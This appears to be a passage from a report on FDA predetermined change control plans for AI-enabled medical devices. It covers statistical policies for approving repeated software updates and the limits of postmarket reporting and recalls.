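FDA then issued detailed guidance for AI in December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025. The only change mentioned in The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) is the removal of references to Biden-era AI policy, although a law firm alert by Brown and Szewczyk (2025) treated the reissue as new final guidance. The 2024 text had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. FDA's summary of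 the reissued guidance (2025) describes the same kind of plan, available through the same three routes to market. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for devices in general among the agency's priorities.

### The three parts of a plan

Under the current guidance, a plan starts with a description of modifications, in which the company lists each change, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. The company also states how often it expects to release updates, whether a person or the software itself will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

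The modification protocol explains how the company will make and check each change. It has four components:

- For data management, the company explains how it will collect new cases, establish the correct diagnosis for each, and keep the test data away from its developers. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.
- For retraining, it identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or signs of drift.
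- For performance evaluation, it sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. It compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one, partly because small losses could otherwise build up over many updates.
- For the update procedure, it describes how it will install the new version, inform users and watch for problems. The FDA also asks whether the company has a plan for returning to the previous version.

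The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination. Two changes that are harmless alone may cause problems together. For example, one update might make a program more sensitive to faint signs of disease, while another lets it read lower-quality scans. With both updates, the program might mistake noise in poor scans for disease.

If the company and the FDA can't agree on a plan, the company can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device. Once a plan is in force, the company has to follow it exactly. Selling a version that departs from the plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

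The FDA wants the label to tell users that the device has a plan for updates and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. After each update, the company should revise the label to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The label should leave out changes the company has not yet made, because these could mislead users about the version they have.

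### Which changes fit

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. With few exceptions, it must also keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical products:

| Software | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | Warning before the patient becomes unstable |
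| Analysis of skin lesion photographs | Use on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| X-ray check for misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

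The last row shows that listing a change is not enough if the company departs from the protocol. In the intensive care example, the retrained model predicts instability before it starts, which may be an improvement. The company still has to apply because it did not foresee this ability and the plan contains no test for it.

### A plan for a stroke program

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on CT scans from scanner brands A and B, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and wants to add brand C. The FDA says new makes of scanner are among the changes that may suit a plan. The type of scan can affect performance; Harrison.ai's stroke program, for instance, was less sensitive on thick scan slices than on thin ones.

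| Item | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model to read brand C scans as well, with the same users, purpose and type of alert |
| Training data | 3,000 brand C scans from 12 hospitals |
| Test set | 600 brand C scans and 600 brand A and B scans from eight other hospitals, with strokes on half of each group |
| Correct diagnosis | Majority view of three specialists who can't see the software's answer |
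| Threshold for brand C | The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity both start above 85% |
| Threshold for brands A and B | The confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity or specificity, compared with the original version |
| Main risk | Learning to read brand C makes the model worse on the other brands |
| Release | An employee approves the new version, updates the label and emails every hospital |
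| After release | Specialists check a sample of brand C cases each month, and the company withdraws the version if sensitivity falls below 85% |

The brand C test scans include 300 strokes, and the new version must find at least 268 of them to pass that part of the test. If it finds 270, its sensitivity is 90% and the confidence interval starts at about 86%, so it passes.

Suppose that on brands A and B the original version finds 270 of 300 strokes and the new one finds 266. The new version misses ten that the original found but finds six that the original missed. The estimated loss is 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.3. Even a 3.9-point loss is within the five-point margin, so the new version passes here too. If its specificity is also good enough, the company can release it immediately, without waiting the five months that a typical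 510(k) for an AI device takes.

Now suppose the new version finds only 261 of the 300 brand C strokes. Its sensitivity is 87%, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 83%, so it fails. The company records the failure and does not release the version. Hospitals with the older scanner brands keep their current software, and hospitals with brand C scanners still cannot use it.

The company may repeat a failed test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as files damaged during transfer. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) explains that only an "unresolvable failure" rules out the change. But the company can't lower the threshold to 80% or drop the most difficult scans, since changing the protocol would normally require a new application. It also can't keep retraining the model and testing it on the same 600 scans until one version passes, unless the plan has safeguards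 against passing by luck.

A good version can still fail the test. If the new version's true sensitivity on brand C is 90%, the same as the original's on the older brands, it has about a three in ten chance of finding fewer than 268 of the 300 strokes. Testing it on 600 strokes instead would cut the risk of failing to about one in twenty. The company has to choose the size of the test when it writes the plan, often before it knows how easily it can get scans from the new brand.

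### How many devices have a plan

Few companies use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology.

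The two counts are hard to reconcile. If that 2024 sample had 28 plans, Dabek's total would leave only 15 among the other 626 devices, or 2.4%. The researchers may have searched the FDA's records differently or used different definitions of a plan. On either count, at least five out of six devices had no plan.

Neither count distinguishes plans that cover retraining from those that cover something simpler, such as a new scanner. One company has used its plan to update Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the company retrained the model and tested it on a locked test set that included no patients from the training set. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the company checked that it was not inferior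 to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

It is unclear whether any authorised plan lets a model learn continuously, with no person approving each new version. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates and suggests that companies limit how much an update can change. But all the examples in its guidance are hypothetical, and in each one the company tests the changed software before releasing it. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the December 2024 guidance, described all the AI devices then on the market as locked. A company planning automatic updates would have to answer harder questions, such as how to establish the correct diagnosis for each new case without a specialist.

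Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that the barriers had not yet been identified. One barrier may be the extra work at the start, since the company must design tests for changes it may never make. Another may be that a company can't add its first plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to its own device. Baumhardt regrets this restriction, though a company can use the shorter application to revise an existing plan. Some companies may also find that an ordinary 510(k) is quick enough for the few updates they make.

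### Japan and the European Union

Japan's scheme, Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice (IDATEN), began in September 2020, more than two years before Congress passed section 515C. Once the regulator confirms a company's plan for improving a device, the company can make the improvement by notifying the regulator instead of applying again. Under the FDA's guidance, a company need not notify the agency before each release. It documents the change in its own records and summarises it for the FDA in its next application, if it makes one. Requiring notice would add little work and give the FDA a record of which plans companies use.

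The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets EU rules, when a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. It exempts changes that the company defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the company must provide, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU device law. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

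EU device law does not yet have an exception like the AI Act's, so an update that fits the AI Act's exception could still need a new assessment as a medical device. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the device rules. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for software change control plans, which have three parts much like those in the FDA's plans. It warned that differences between countries could still create difficulties for companies that sell the same product in several of them.

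### Criticisms of the plans

A plan can cover only changes that the company foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that companies with innovative AI often can't predict what they will want to change. Prediction is especially difficult for a product built on another company's language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA has suggested re-benchmarking broadly similar devices when they are modified. The restriction on plans is reasonable because the FDA can't judge a test for a change that nobody has described. But it means plans are best suited to routine maintenance and help least with unexpected improvements.

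Public information about the plans is also limited. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, leaving out trade secrets. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. For about one plan in ten, a hospital could not learn from the summary what the company was allowed to change. Even a summary that mentions a protocol may give too little detail to judge whether the performance requirements are strict.

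Users may not notice an update either. Of the plans that explained how the company would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, while only 33% included a message in the software and 30% included writing to users directly. A radiologist who has used a program for two years has little reason to reread its instructions. If an update makes the program more sensitive but less specific, a radiologist who doesn't know about it may trust its alerts too much.

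Gerke and colleagues object to reviewing the software apart from the people who use it. They use a version of the FDA's intensive care example in which the alarm sounds 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable. Staff who see nothing wrong when the alarm sounds may start to ignore it, even though the earlier warning seems like an improvement. Insurers can also affect the outcome, because a doctor who is free to overrule the software may rarely do so if the insurer pays only for the treatment the software recommends.

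Gerke and colleagues write that a regulator could, in principle, authorise software for particular hospitals and trained users. Britain's fertility regulator does something similar when it licenses individual clinics to carry out certain techniques. Gerke and colleagues accept that the FDA could not realistically do this, because it lacks the staff and perhaps the legal power, and does not regulate the practice of medicine. As first steps, they suggest studying how doctors and nurses react to the software, training users, and monitoring performance in hospitals.

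How much this matters depends on whether an update changes what users see or do. In the stroke example, doctors at hospitals with the older scanners get the same kind of alert as before, so a test on stored scans covers most of what could go wrong there. Such a test would not be enough for an update that doubled the number of alerts. The FDA partly allows for this difference in its guidance by asking companies whether testing on stored data is sufficient and whether they need to study how people use the new version.

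Requiring an ordinary 510(k) for each update would not fix this problem, because applicants seldom submit clinical data with those either. But with a plan, the FDA gives up the chance to check each test result before release. A company that has paid for retraining wants its new version to pass, and the company itself decides whether a failed test had an unrelated cause. The FDA can inspect the records later, but by then hospitals may have used the new version on thousands of patients.

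## Statistical rules for approving repeated updates

A change control plan can let a company release many versions of its software, as long as each passes a test that the FDA approved in advance. A test that is strict enough for one release may be too weak for twenty, because each release is another chance to approve a bad update. In 2019, the year the FDA first proposed such plans, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

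In Feng and colleagues' model, a company proposes a new version at regular intervals, such as every month. A fixed rule approves or rejects it using data from patients seen after the proposal, and hospitals then use the most recently approved version. The company can propose anything, including a worse product. The model allows this partly because companies sometimes change a product for commercial reasons, such as to advertise it as new or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.

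### What makes an update acceptable

An update is acceptable if at least one measure of performance is better than the reference version's and none is worse by more than its non-inferiority margin. One of the paper's examples is the stroke-alert software that the FDA authorised in 2018, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. With a margin of two percentage points on each measure, a version with 86% and 91% would be acceptable. A version with 84% and 95% would lose too much sensitivity, and one with 86% and 88% would improve neither measure.

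The company never knows these figures exactly, so it has to run a statistical test. The test assumes that the update is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. At a 5% error rate, an unacceptable update has at most a 5% chance of passing.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that approving every update that shows no statistically significant harm would be a much weaker rule. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 strokes and the new one finds 84, missing 12 that the old one found and finding 6 that the old one missed. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of 14 percentage points. Under the weaker rule, a company could get a bad update approved by testing it on too few patients.

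### How simple rules fail

Even a proper test will eventually pass a bad update if a company submits enough of them. If a company proposes 20 unacceptable updates and tests each independently at a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This is a pessimistic case, since few companies would propose only bad updates. If only 4 of the 20 were unacceptable, the chance would be 19%.

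The other problem can arise even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose the company compares each version only with the last one, with a two-point margin. Sensitivity could then fall two points at a time from 85% to 75% over five approvals, as long as specificity rose slightly each time. Few doctors would accept a ten-point loss of sensitivity for slightly higher specificity, even if each step was acceptable. If the company alternated between lowering sensitivity to raise specificity and doing the reverse, it could end up with a version worse than the original on both.

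This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved. It would usually be slower than in this example, because a version that loses the full two points would rarely pass a test with a 5% error rate. Versions with smaller losses are more likely to pass, especially when the test uses a lot of data.

### Four approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared several policies, which they called automatic algorithmic change protocols (aACPs). The two simplest test each update at a 5% error rate and differ only in the reference version:

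- aACP-Baseline compares every update with the original version. This prevents a long slide below the original, but it offers little protection for improvements made since.
- aACP-Reset compares every update with the version now in use. This protects recent improvements, but it allows bio-creep.

Neither policy limits the number of errors over a series of updates. The other two do, and both require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

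aACP-BAC limits the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a set period. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so bio-creep counts as an error. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps, or roughly one every 75 steps. The policy combines three statistical methods.

Group-sequential testing lets the company check the results several times as patient data accumulate. Each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck, so the company has to divide the permitted error rate among the checks. A good update can pass early, and an update that has not passed by a deadline is dropped.

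Under gate-keeping, the company compares the update with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the company can run every comparison at the full error rate allowed for that update.

Alpha-investing treats the permitted error as a budget (alpha is the usual symbol for a test's error rate). Each test of an update uses part of the budget, which the company gets back when the test is old enough to leave the window. If a budget of 0.2 were spread evenly over about 15 updates, each test would have an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%.

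aACP-BABR adds a reward for progress. It designates an approved version as a benchmark if the version is shown to be better than the previous benchmark on every measure. It then limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and applies a similar limit to bad benchmarks. One new benchmark within the window doubles the budget from 0.2 to 0.4, so a company with a good record can get later updates approved more easily. Counting approvals instead of benchmarks would be easy to exploit, because a company could switch back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

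### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, the proposed versions steadily deteriorated. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures.

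The table gives sensitivity, and the results for specificity were similar. For the large improvements, it shows the average over the whole period because nearly all the policies ended at about 80%.

| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Decline and improvement: final version | Large improvements: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
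| aACP-Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| aACP-Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

aACP-Reset did badly when the proposals steadily declined. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity both fell by about seven points. aACP-Baseline failed when proposals got better and then worse, because the original version was so poor that almost anything beat it. At its worst, it made an average of 6.3 bad approvals in a single window. The policies with error control avoided both failures.

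But they were slower to approve good updates. With large improvements, average sensitivity was 1.8 percentage points lower under aACP-BAC than under aACP-Reset, or 18 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with the disease. The paper's text reports a 4% difference between the final versions under aACP-BABR and aACP-Reset, but its table shows almost none. The drawback was that patients waited longer for the better versions.

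In a fourth simulation, the company kept retraining one model on more and more patients. Average sensitivity was 92.2% if every update was approved, 84.0% under aACP-Reset and 82.5% under both policies with error control. Most of the loss therefore came from requiring a test at all, and protecting against accumulated errors lowered sensitivity by only another 1.5 points. The example exaggerates the value of approving updates quickly, because the model started with data from only 20 patients and a sensitivity of 57%. A device that has already passed FDA review should have less room to improve.

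Based on these results, error control seems worthwhile if there is a real chance that a company will propose bad updates. If nearly all its updates are good, aACP-Reset does slightly better. Regulators often can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with. This is an argument for aACP-BABR, which gives a company more freedom only after it demonstrates progress.

### When patients or medical practice change

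These guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues found that their policies still worked if performance varied over time but the ranking of the versions did not. The policies failed when the ranking kept changing. In that simulation, each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, and aACP-BAC sometimes approved one at such a time. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if the company had never updated the software.

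In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposed a more flexible method called learning to approve. It runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently led to fewer errors. The software can also abstain and leave the decision to the doctor. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty that represents the harm of having no prediction. When the patient population changes quickly, the method learns to abstain more often.

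Feng proved that the average error, counting each abstention as a fixed penalty, stays below that penalty plus a margin. This holds whatever versions the company proposes, as long as the change in patients from one step to the next stays within a known limit. In the simulations, the penalty equaled the original version's error and the margin was 60% of the penalty, so the guarantee allowed an average error up to 60% higher than the original's. The method did much better than that, and the form of it that searched over 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies in every simulation.

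Feng also tried the method on a model that predicted death in hospital, using records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston. Over ten years, the error of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Learning to approve kept the average error at about 0.08. Approving every retrained model without a test gave a lower average of 0.075, but nobody could have known beforehand that this would be safe.

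The method would be awkward to use in a hospital. The software in use is a weighted blend of versions that can change at every step, and it makes no prediction for patients chosen at random. The method also needs a correct diagnosis or outcome for every monitored patient. For the GRAIL blood test, which Feng, Emerson and Simon use as an example, finding out who had cancer could take up to 30 months.

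Changes in the test data can also make an update look better than it is. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and other FDA scientists (2026) give an example in which the old version scores 0.6 on the old test set and the new version scores 0.8 on a new one. If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new test set, the update has not improved the score, and the new patients are just easier to diagnose. Burgon and colleagues measure "learning" by comparing both versions on the new data. They measure "potential" by how much worse the old version does on the new data than on the old, and "retention" by how well the new version does on earlier test sets.

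The three measures were tested on chest X-rays, using simulated changes in the mix of patients. When only the last layer of the model could change, the model kept its performance on earlier patients but gradually did worse on current ones. A company could use the measures to find out why performance had changed, but they do not set a threshold for approving an update.

### Using the same test data again

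All the aACP policies require new data for each update, which is expensive when specialists have to establish every diagnosis. The company in the earlier stroke example would save a lot of money if it could reuse its 600 brand C scans to test every new version. But it could then learn which changes happen to do well on those particular scans, even if it only finds out whether each version passed.

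Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, measured this danger in a simulation. A developer made 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible. The developer tested each change on the same 100 patients at a 10% error rate, and after a success made further changes in the same direction. At least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

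The obvious correction, dividing the permitted error among all the versions that the company might propose, would make most good updates fail. Each proposal can depend on which earlier ones passed, so even 15 rounds of testing involve 32,767 possible versions, and each would get a tiny share of the permitted error.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues found less wasteful methods. When a version passes, its share of the allowed error probability goes to later tests. The methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to pass or fail together. In the most effective method, the company describes in advance how it expects to retrain the model, and updates that stay close to this description are easier to approve. All these methods kept the chance of approving any inferior version to 10%. In a second simulation, with 800 test patients and up to 15 mostly good updates,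 the obvious correction approved an average of two updates, and the most effective method approved 5.5.

Another way to save money is to collect new cases but have specialists diagnose fewer of them. If two versions give the same answer for a patient, they are both right or both wrong, so that patient's diagnosis does not affect the difference in their accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore checks an update by having specialists diagnose only the cases where the versions disagree. If the versions agree on 95% of scans, specialists need to examine only about one in twenty. The company would still need other data to find out how accurate either version is.

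Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates that had looked better on the data used to choose them. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of the updates were no better, or worse, on separate data. Sunaryono's method tests each update on patients whose data were not used to select it, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, this reduced the share of accepted updates that were not real improvements from 20% to zero. However, the tasks came from only six sources, and the method judges one update at a time without limiting errors over a long series of updates.

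Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) limited errors over an unlimited series of updates in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. They studied AI agents that analyse experiments, such as studies of whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. Each new version of an agent gets a smaller share of the error budget than the last. The first gets about 61% of the part set aside for updates and the tenth about 0.6%, and the shares never total more than 100%. The chance of ever deploying a version with too high a rate of false positive conclusions was at most 0.5%.

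This works because Sun and colleagues can simulate as many new experiments as they need to test the next version under a stricter limit. A company cannot get data from new stroke patients on demand. Simulated scans might help, but the guarantee would apply only to patients who resemble the simulated ones.

### When the software changes the outcomes it predicts

When doctors act on a warning from the software, they can prevent the predicted event, which creates a problem for training the next version. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission to hospital. The software identifies the risk, doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. A new version trained on these patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate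 the danger of the drug.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of admission with ordinary care and a 10% risk with extra care. Version 1 predicts 40%, so doctors provide extra care and only 10% are admitted. Version 2 is trained on these results and predicts 10%. If doctors then stop the extra care, 40% are admitted, and version 3 goes back to predicting 40%. Liley and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can make predictions alternate like this forever. Predictions can also settle at a level that includes the effect of the software's own warnings, and so underestimate the risk for patients who would not get the extra care.

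None of the approval policies above would reliably prevent this. Version 2 predicts more accurately while version 1 is in use, so it could fairly pass a test on new patients. It becomes dangerous only when it replaces version 1, whose warnings were keeping patients out of hospital.

Scotland's health service faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admission within a year. Family doctors could see version 3's scores from about 2012, and the data for version 4 came from 2013 to 2018, so version 3 may have affected who was admitted. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) found that version 4 was more accurate. Among the 50,000 people it ranked as highest risk, about 4,000 more were later admitted than among version 3's top 50,000.

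They proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. This is simple but slightly reduces accuracy. It may become less practical with each update, because taking the highest of many scores would make more and more patients look high-risk.

A more direct solution is to keep a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. Their outcomes show what happens without the software, so the company can use them to train and test the next version. But if the software works, those patients miss its benefits. The hold-out group is therefore easier to justify while there is doubt about whether the software helps than after a trial has shown that it saves lives.

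Software can also make its own predictions come true. If it wrongly predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the deaths will make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after release and still cause harm, while a loss of accuracy can be a sign that it is helping. A rule based only on accuracy could therefore approve a harmful update and reject a useful one. Feng, Emerson and Simon limited their policies to software that regulators judge by predictive accuracy, and left software judged by patients' outcomes to later research.

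### Whether regulators require such rules

No regulator appears to require a limit on errors across a whole series of updates. The FDA helped to fund the 2022 study of test data, and four FDA scientists co-authored it. But in the agency's guidance on change control plans, "should" means only a recommendation. The agency could still impose a rule on a particular company by authorising a plan that contains it.

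The FDA's recommendation to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one prevents the slide from 85% to 75%. With a two-point margin, no version with a sensitivity below 83% would be acceptable. But if an early update raised sensitivity from 85% to 90%, later versions could fall to 88%, 86% and 84% without breaking either limit, and patients would lose the whole improvement. aACP-BAC would reject the version with 86%, because it is four points worse than the best version already approved. Also comparing each update with the best earlier version would fix most of this problem with little extra effort.

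The recommended comparisons also do not limit how many bad updates pass by chance. This matters little for a company that releases one version a year, but much more for one that retrains its model every week. Feng, Emerson and Simon concede that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

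## Whether monitoring after release catches harm

Even a strict test before each update can't show how the software will perform a year later, when a hospital may have new scanners, different patients and busier staff. The AI100 panel hoped that reliable reporting after release would catch what tests miss and so allow faster approval. Monitoring has to be fast as well as accurate, because in the three-policy example, early approval with withdrawal saved more lives than a one-year trial only if a harmful tool came off the market within about 1.6 years.

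### Reports, recalls and required studies

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE).

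In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that is defective or breaks the FDA's rules. Companies start most recalls themselves. For software, the remedy may be a patch or a warning to users, so hospitals may keep using a recalled program.

Apart from studies tied to premarket approval, the FDA can use section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to order surveillance of some class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. But 510(k) clearance does not automatically trigger such an order, so the agency relies mainly on reports and recalls for most AI-enabled devices.

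### What the reports leave out

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023, using a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. A machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor together accounted for 63% of the reports. The four most-reported product types account for 82% in the paper's table, so its text is wrong to say that more than 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices.

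Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE for 903 AI devices and found no reports for 851 of them (94%). Report counts are a poor measure of safety, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues add that a product with many reports may simply have a manufacturer that reports diligently. One patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

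The reports that do exist are often incomplete. Every report in Babic and colleagues' sample lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Some categories were also misleading. Two reports recorded a death, but neither family thought the glucose monitor was responsible. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative for a patient with serious chest pain, and the company traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

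A missed diagnosis may never produce a report. If software fails to flag a stroke and the radiologist also misses it, the radiologist has no reason to report anything. When the patient becomes ill two weeks later, it looks like ordinary illness, and the doctors treating her may not know that software analyzed the earlier scan. Anyone who did investigate would have to find out which version was running and whether the algorithm, the scanner or a person was at fault. MAUDE's main categories (malfunction, injury and death) do not help identify the version or the cause.

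Some faults also can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That is not necessarily a mistake, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but a system built to record individual incidents has no natural place for it. Such a system also misses software so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

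### What recalls measure

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43.4% came within a year of clearance.

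That last figure is a share of recall events, so devices with many recalls weigh heavily in it. As a share of devices, about 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Lee and colleagues note that the share of early recalls is about double that for all 510(k) devices, and suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. But many AI devices were too new in 2024 to have had a late recall, which would raise the early share even if AI devices were no less reliable than others.

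Ren and colleagues counted fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903 (4.8%), up to August 2024. They found a recall rate of 2.1% for standalone software and 12.1% for software combined with hardware, so the overall rate reflects scanners and other machines more than diagnostic programs.

This also complicates Lee and colleagues' finding that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for whether the device included hardware. Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Better studies before release may well prevent recalls, but these findings are weak evidence that they do.

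Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE, and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched, for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by product and company name, so they could have missed some matches. Still, someone watching only these public sources would apparently have had no warning of about half the recalls.

A recall happens only when someone finds a fault, thinks it serious enough to act on and classes the remedy as a recall. Lee and colleagues' count leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company could fix a dangerous error in a routine update without being counted. A company that checks its products carefully may also have more recalls than one that doesn't. The 2.1% rate for standalone software could mean that the software is safe or that its failures are hard to detect.

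### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software on 500 patients a month, ten of whom (2%) have the disease. If the software's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%, it will miss about one more case a month, which no individual doctor is likely to notice.

A statistical check could notice it, given enough confirmed cases. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number it needs is

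n = (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 91

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the decline. Among 91 sick patients, software that still worked properly would find about 77, and the worse version would find about 68. Since only 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs to know the outcomes of 4,550 patients to get 91 cases, which takes nine months.

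| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients with known outcomes | Time if all outcomes are known | Time if a quarter are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 25 | 1,250 | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 4,550 | 9 months | 3 years |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 17,100 | 2.9 years | 11 years |

Nine months is well within the 1.6-year limit from the three-policy example, but three years is far outside it. To detect the ten-point fall within 1.6 years, the hospital would need outcomes for about half its patients. These are hard to collect because the hospital must follow up the patients the software cleared as well as those it flagged. If it investigates only the alarms, it learns how many were false but doesn't find the missed cases. Some patients will also go elsewhere for treatment, and privacy rules make it harder to match their records.

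The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes a single check at the end. A hospital that checked the results every month would need more cases to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm.

If ten hospitals of this size pooled their data, they would collect 91 cases in less than a month. But if the decline affected only one of them, perhaps because it had bought a new scanner, the combined sensitivity would fall only from 85% to 84%. The hospitals would also need to check their results separately, with only ten cases each a month.

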